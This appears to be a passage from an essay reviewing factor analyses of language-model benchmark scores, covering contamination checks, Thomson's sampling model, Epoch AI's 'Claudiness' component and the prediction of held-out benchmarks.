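Zhou and colleagues looked for contamination without using fresh questions. They fitted item response curves to 12 models' answers and found unusually high guessing rates for many questions in several benchmarks. They took these rates as a warning sign, since a weak model might know an answer from its training data. They did not check whether the questions appeared in that data.

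A high guessing rate can have other causes, such as a clue in the wording or a correct answer that is easy to pick out. With only 12 answers per question, it can also arise by chance. The method is also poorly suited to finding leaks that help only strong models, because such a leak would make the curve steeper and leave the guessing rate low. The question would then look unusually good at separating models.

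Comparing models released before and after a benchmark does not solve the problem. Xiao and Cheng tried this with the same 12 models, but for nine of the 11 benchmarks, no model was old enough to serve as a clean comparison. They then tried 69 models from HELM, but the older models were also much weaker. The sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K depended on how they weighted the questions.

### The comparison that could settle the question

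No published study appears to have repeated a factor analysis after removing contaminated tests or models. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they gave the models equal practice and did not remove leaked test data.

A researcher could test this directly by giving the same models an original and a fresh version of every benchmark, with several benchmarks for each ability. They would factor-analyse the two sets of scores separately and compare the number of factors, their loadings and their correlations. Resampling whole model families would show whether any differences exceed chance. The fresh questions would need to be as difficult as the originals, or the comparison could produce a difficulty factor.

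Analysing the original and fresh versions together could then identify contamination. Each benchmark would need its own small factor for what its two versions share. If the original versions also shared a factor across unrelated subjects, and the fresh versions did not load on it, contamination would be the likely cause. Adding a few deliberately contaminated models would show whether the analysis can detect a known amount of contamination. Xiao and Cheng's public data contain 47 models' results on original, reworded and new questions, which is enough for a first attempt. However, the data cover only four benchmarks, too few to test for most group factors.

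## What do the extracted factors mean?

A general factor can support the claim that a single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores well, or the claim that a single property of models produces those scores. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it doesn't establish the second, because quite different causes can give the same correlations.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses thermometers and economic indexes to illustrate the difference between a factor that causes scores and one that only summarizes them. If several poor thermometers rise and fall together, their common factor is temperature, which causes every reading. An economic index also summarizes many figures, but it doesn't cause any of them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the trait behind Epoch AI's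 Capabilities Index as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks", which is closer to the economic index.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman had argued that only a general factor could produce a "hierarchy", a table of correlations in which any two columns keep a constant ratio. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, came close to producing one with dice. Each of his ten "tests" was the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five, so no die was common to all ten tests.

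The correlation between two such tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. One test had 20 dice, another had 21, and they shared five, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson and a group of students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing 36 boys. Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, came out at 1.04. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that the criterion should have detected it. Thomson also stressed that the result didn't settle whether general ability exists.

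*A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, describes how Thomson later replaced the hand-made groups with many small "bonds" that each test samples. Suppose there are N independent abilities, and test i draws at random on a proportion pᵢ of them. Two tests then share about Npᵢpⱼ abilities, and their variances are Npᵢ and Npⱼ, so

correlation = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

A one-factor solution with loadings of √pᵢ would give exactly this result. The factor corresponds to the sum of all N abilities. It summarizes the models well, but no single thing inside them produces it.

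*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a research note, suggests looking beyond correlations. If there are fewer factors than tests, the models' expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, but they need not if there are more abilities than tests. However, observed scores include noise, and the note doesn't work out a usable way to check for this.

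Researchers can also look inside language models. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) used specially written questions to find the parameters most important for each of ten abilities, then disabled those parameters to see which benchmark scores fell. This method treats each benchmark as a mixture of overlapping abilities, much as Thomson did. But the study chose the ten abilities in advance, so it can't show that they are the right ones.

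### Mutualism and process overlap

In the mutualism account, abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a larger vocabulary may help a person reason, and better reasoning may help them learn words. In van der Maas and colleagues' equations, each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two abilities have unrelated limits and each adds 0.4 times its level to the other, their correlation is about 0.69. If all the abilities strengthen one another equally, the correlations are identical to those from one factor with equal loadings.

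Process overlap theory, a newer version of Thomson's idea, proposes that tests draw on some processes specific to their subject and on others, such as attention control, that many subjects need. Critics of Thomson's account object that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues question how robust that finding is.

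### What could make all scores rise together?

Thomson's account seems to require that tests of language models share many of the abilities they draw on. If the abilities were independent, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would mean that each test draws on 73% of all abilities.

But tests can correlate strongly with much less overlap if the abilities are even slightly related. Suppose there are 100 abilities and each test draws on 30, so that two tests share about nine. If the abilities are independent, the tests correlate at 9/30, or 0.30. If every pair of abilities correlates at just 0.05, the covariance between two tests becomes 9 + 891 × 0.05 = 53.6 and the variance of each becomes 30 + 870 × 0.05 = 73.5, so the tests correlate at 0.73. A common influence that explains only 5% of the variation in each ability can therefore account for most of the variation in test scores.

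Language models have several possible common influences. Larger models trained with more computation may improve at everything. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimize for known benchmarks. Most developers also use similar training methods. These explanations lead to different predictions about a model trained in an unusual way:

| Possible cause | Change in training | Expected effect |
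|---|---|---|
| Scale | Use more computation on the same mix of data | All scores rise |
| Shared training data | Remove most of the mathematics | Mathematics falls, along with any skills learned from it |
| Common training methods | Leave out instruction tuning | Scores fall wherever a test requires following instructions |
| Developers aiming at the same tests | Ignore half of the usual benchmarks | The ignored benchmarks fall behind |
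| One underlying ability | Improve that ability through training on one subject | Scores rise in every subject |

Adding computation can't show whether a factor reflects one ability or many, because it could improve many small abilities at once. Training on a single subject is more informative. In Thomson's dice experiment, one die counted towards four of the ten tests. Fixing that die at six would raise those four totals and leave the rest unchanged, whereas raising a true general factor would raise all ten.

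Existing correlations are consistent with several rows of the table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Developers can train models with particular tests in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default kept the top 10% of the text. If many developers chose data this way for the same benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks could rise together even if no single ability caused the increase.

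### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, 2025) applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Capabilities Index. The analysis kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It combined a model's reasoning settings by taking the highest score on each benchmark. It then applied a logit transformation and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

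The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath among the 12 benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight. Parallel analysis found the second component borderline and the rest consistent with noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
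|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carries out office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts motion from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read this factor as being good at tasks that require a series of actions, but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude", referring to Anthropic's models. The five models that scored highest on the factor were all Claude models: two versions of Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five lowest were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

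The five models that score lowest on the component all come from OpenAI. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so reversing it would give an equally valid component that could be named after OpenAI. The component describes a contrast between two developers' models.

A developer's training priorities alone can produce such a contrast. If one developer trains its models heavily on computer use, they will all do better on computer-use benchmarks than their general level predicts. This can create a second component, just as a shared leak can. Epoch AI notes that the pattern matched Anthropic's public focus on coding and other tasks that require many steps.

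The component may look stronger than it is because several of the models at each end are versions of one another. Filling in missing scores from similar models could also copy one Claude model's strengths on a benchmark to others that were never tested on that benchmark.

Burnham offers two readings of the general component, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

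Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data could be stronger evidence, but that training might carry over well to other tasks.

The essay proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that tests something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

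### How factors get their names

Researchers name a factor by looking for what the tests that load most heavily on it have in common, so the name depends on how they describe those tests. HELM classifies BBQ as a test of social bias, but Burnell and colleagues labelled it inductive reasoning, so it seemed to belong on their reasoning factor. They labelled TruthfulQA as domain knowledge, yet it has the highest loading on the same factor.

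Ten of the 27 tasks were labeled as some kind of reasoning. Seven of these loaded most strongly on the reasoning factor, but so did three tasks with other labels. "Following instructions" might describe the factor about as well, since instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on it, and the loadings are not enough to choose between the two names.

A factor can also reflect which models took which tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four factors to scores from models and groups of people. It named one "Legacy QA" because the benchmarks that defined it were mostly old question-answering tests. For the eight benchmarks that measure this factor most purely, researchers had tested only models from mid-2024 or earlier. The study calls the human lead on this factor a data artifact because no frontier model had taken those tests.

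Only 6% of the cells in that score matrix contained a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs produced the same set only with the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones.

The final four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. Part of that gain probably came from including people, most of whom find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. The gain therefore doesn't show that it takes four axes to describe the scores of models alone.

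### Predicting benchmarks left out of the analysis

A factor is more meaningful if it predicts scores that weren't used to estimate it. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis retained up to three factors.

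They fitted item response curves to 55 models and treated the other ten as new, repeating this with 20 random splits. They used each new model's answers to 16 questions to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below six points. Up to about three points of this error could be random error in the scores, since each task had only 128 test questions.

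They also compared a version with one ability to a version with three, a general ability and two others. The two performed similarly with 16 questions. With 128, the three-ability version had a lower error on every task, and its advantage in mathematics was larger than with 16, so the extra factors carried some real information. The best number of abilities varied with the number of tasks and questions, so prediction didn't show how many abilities there are.

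The 112 tasks were new only for the ten models being tested, because the method had already estimated each question's difficulty from the other 55 models. The random division could also put one subject from a benchmark among the known tasks and another among the left-out ones. Predicting scores on a wholly new kind of benchmark would be harder.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, where 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Their predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release and five scores from the new model, with a median error of 4.83 points.

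These results are good evidence that a few numbers summarize the scores of many models. They don't show the cause, because scores that came from many small abilities, as Thomson proposed, would be equally predictable. Models trained in unusual ways would be a better test. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data* (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions and found that all of them depend on the new model being similar to earlier ones.

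Factor analysis also can't reveal an ability that all models have, or all lack, because such an ability produces no differences between them, as the ADeLe Team points out. The team, which rates the demands of individual questions, instead defined 18 abilities in advance and used them to predict whether 15 models would answer each question correctly. The predictions had an average AUC of 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on new ones, so useful predictions don't require factors extracted from correlations.

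### New batteries and changes in training

A factor should also reappear when different tests measure the same ability. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated detailed mathematical abilities from three benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three, 14 had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. General mathematical skill alone could produce this result. Showing that the abilities are distinct would require each ability's estimate from one benchmark to correlate more strongly with the estimate of the same ability from another benchmark than with that benchmark's estimates of other abilities.

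The most direct way to test what causes a factor is to change how models are trained. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by giving every model the same practice, which shrank the second component. No published study appears to have checked whether training on one subject raises scores on others in the pattern expected from a general factor.

A researcher could train separate copies of one model on mathematics, coding and law, then test each copy only on other subjects. If the general factor is a single ability, a test with a loading of 0.9 should gain 1.5 times as many standard deviations as one with a loading of 0.6, whichever subject the copy was trained on. If tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, the gains should depend on how much each test has in common with the training subject.
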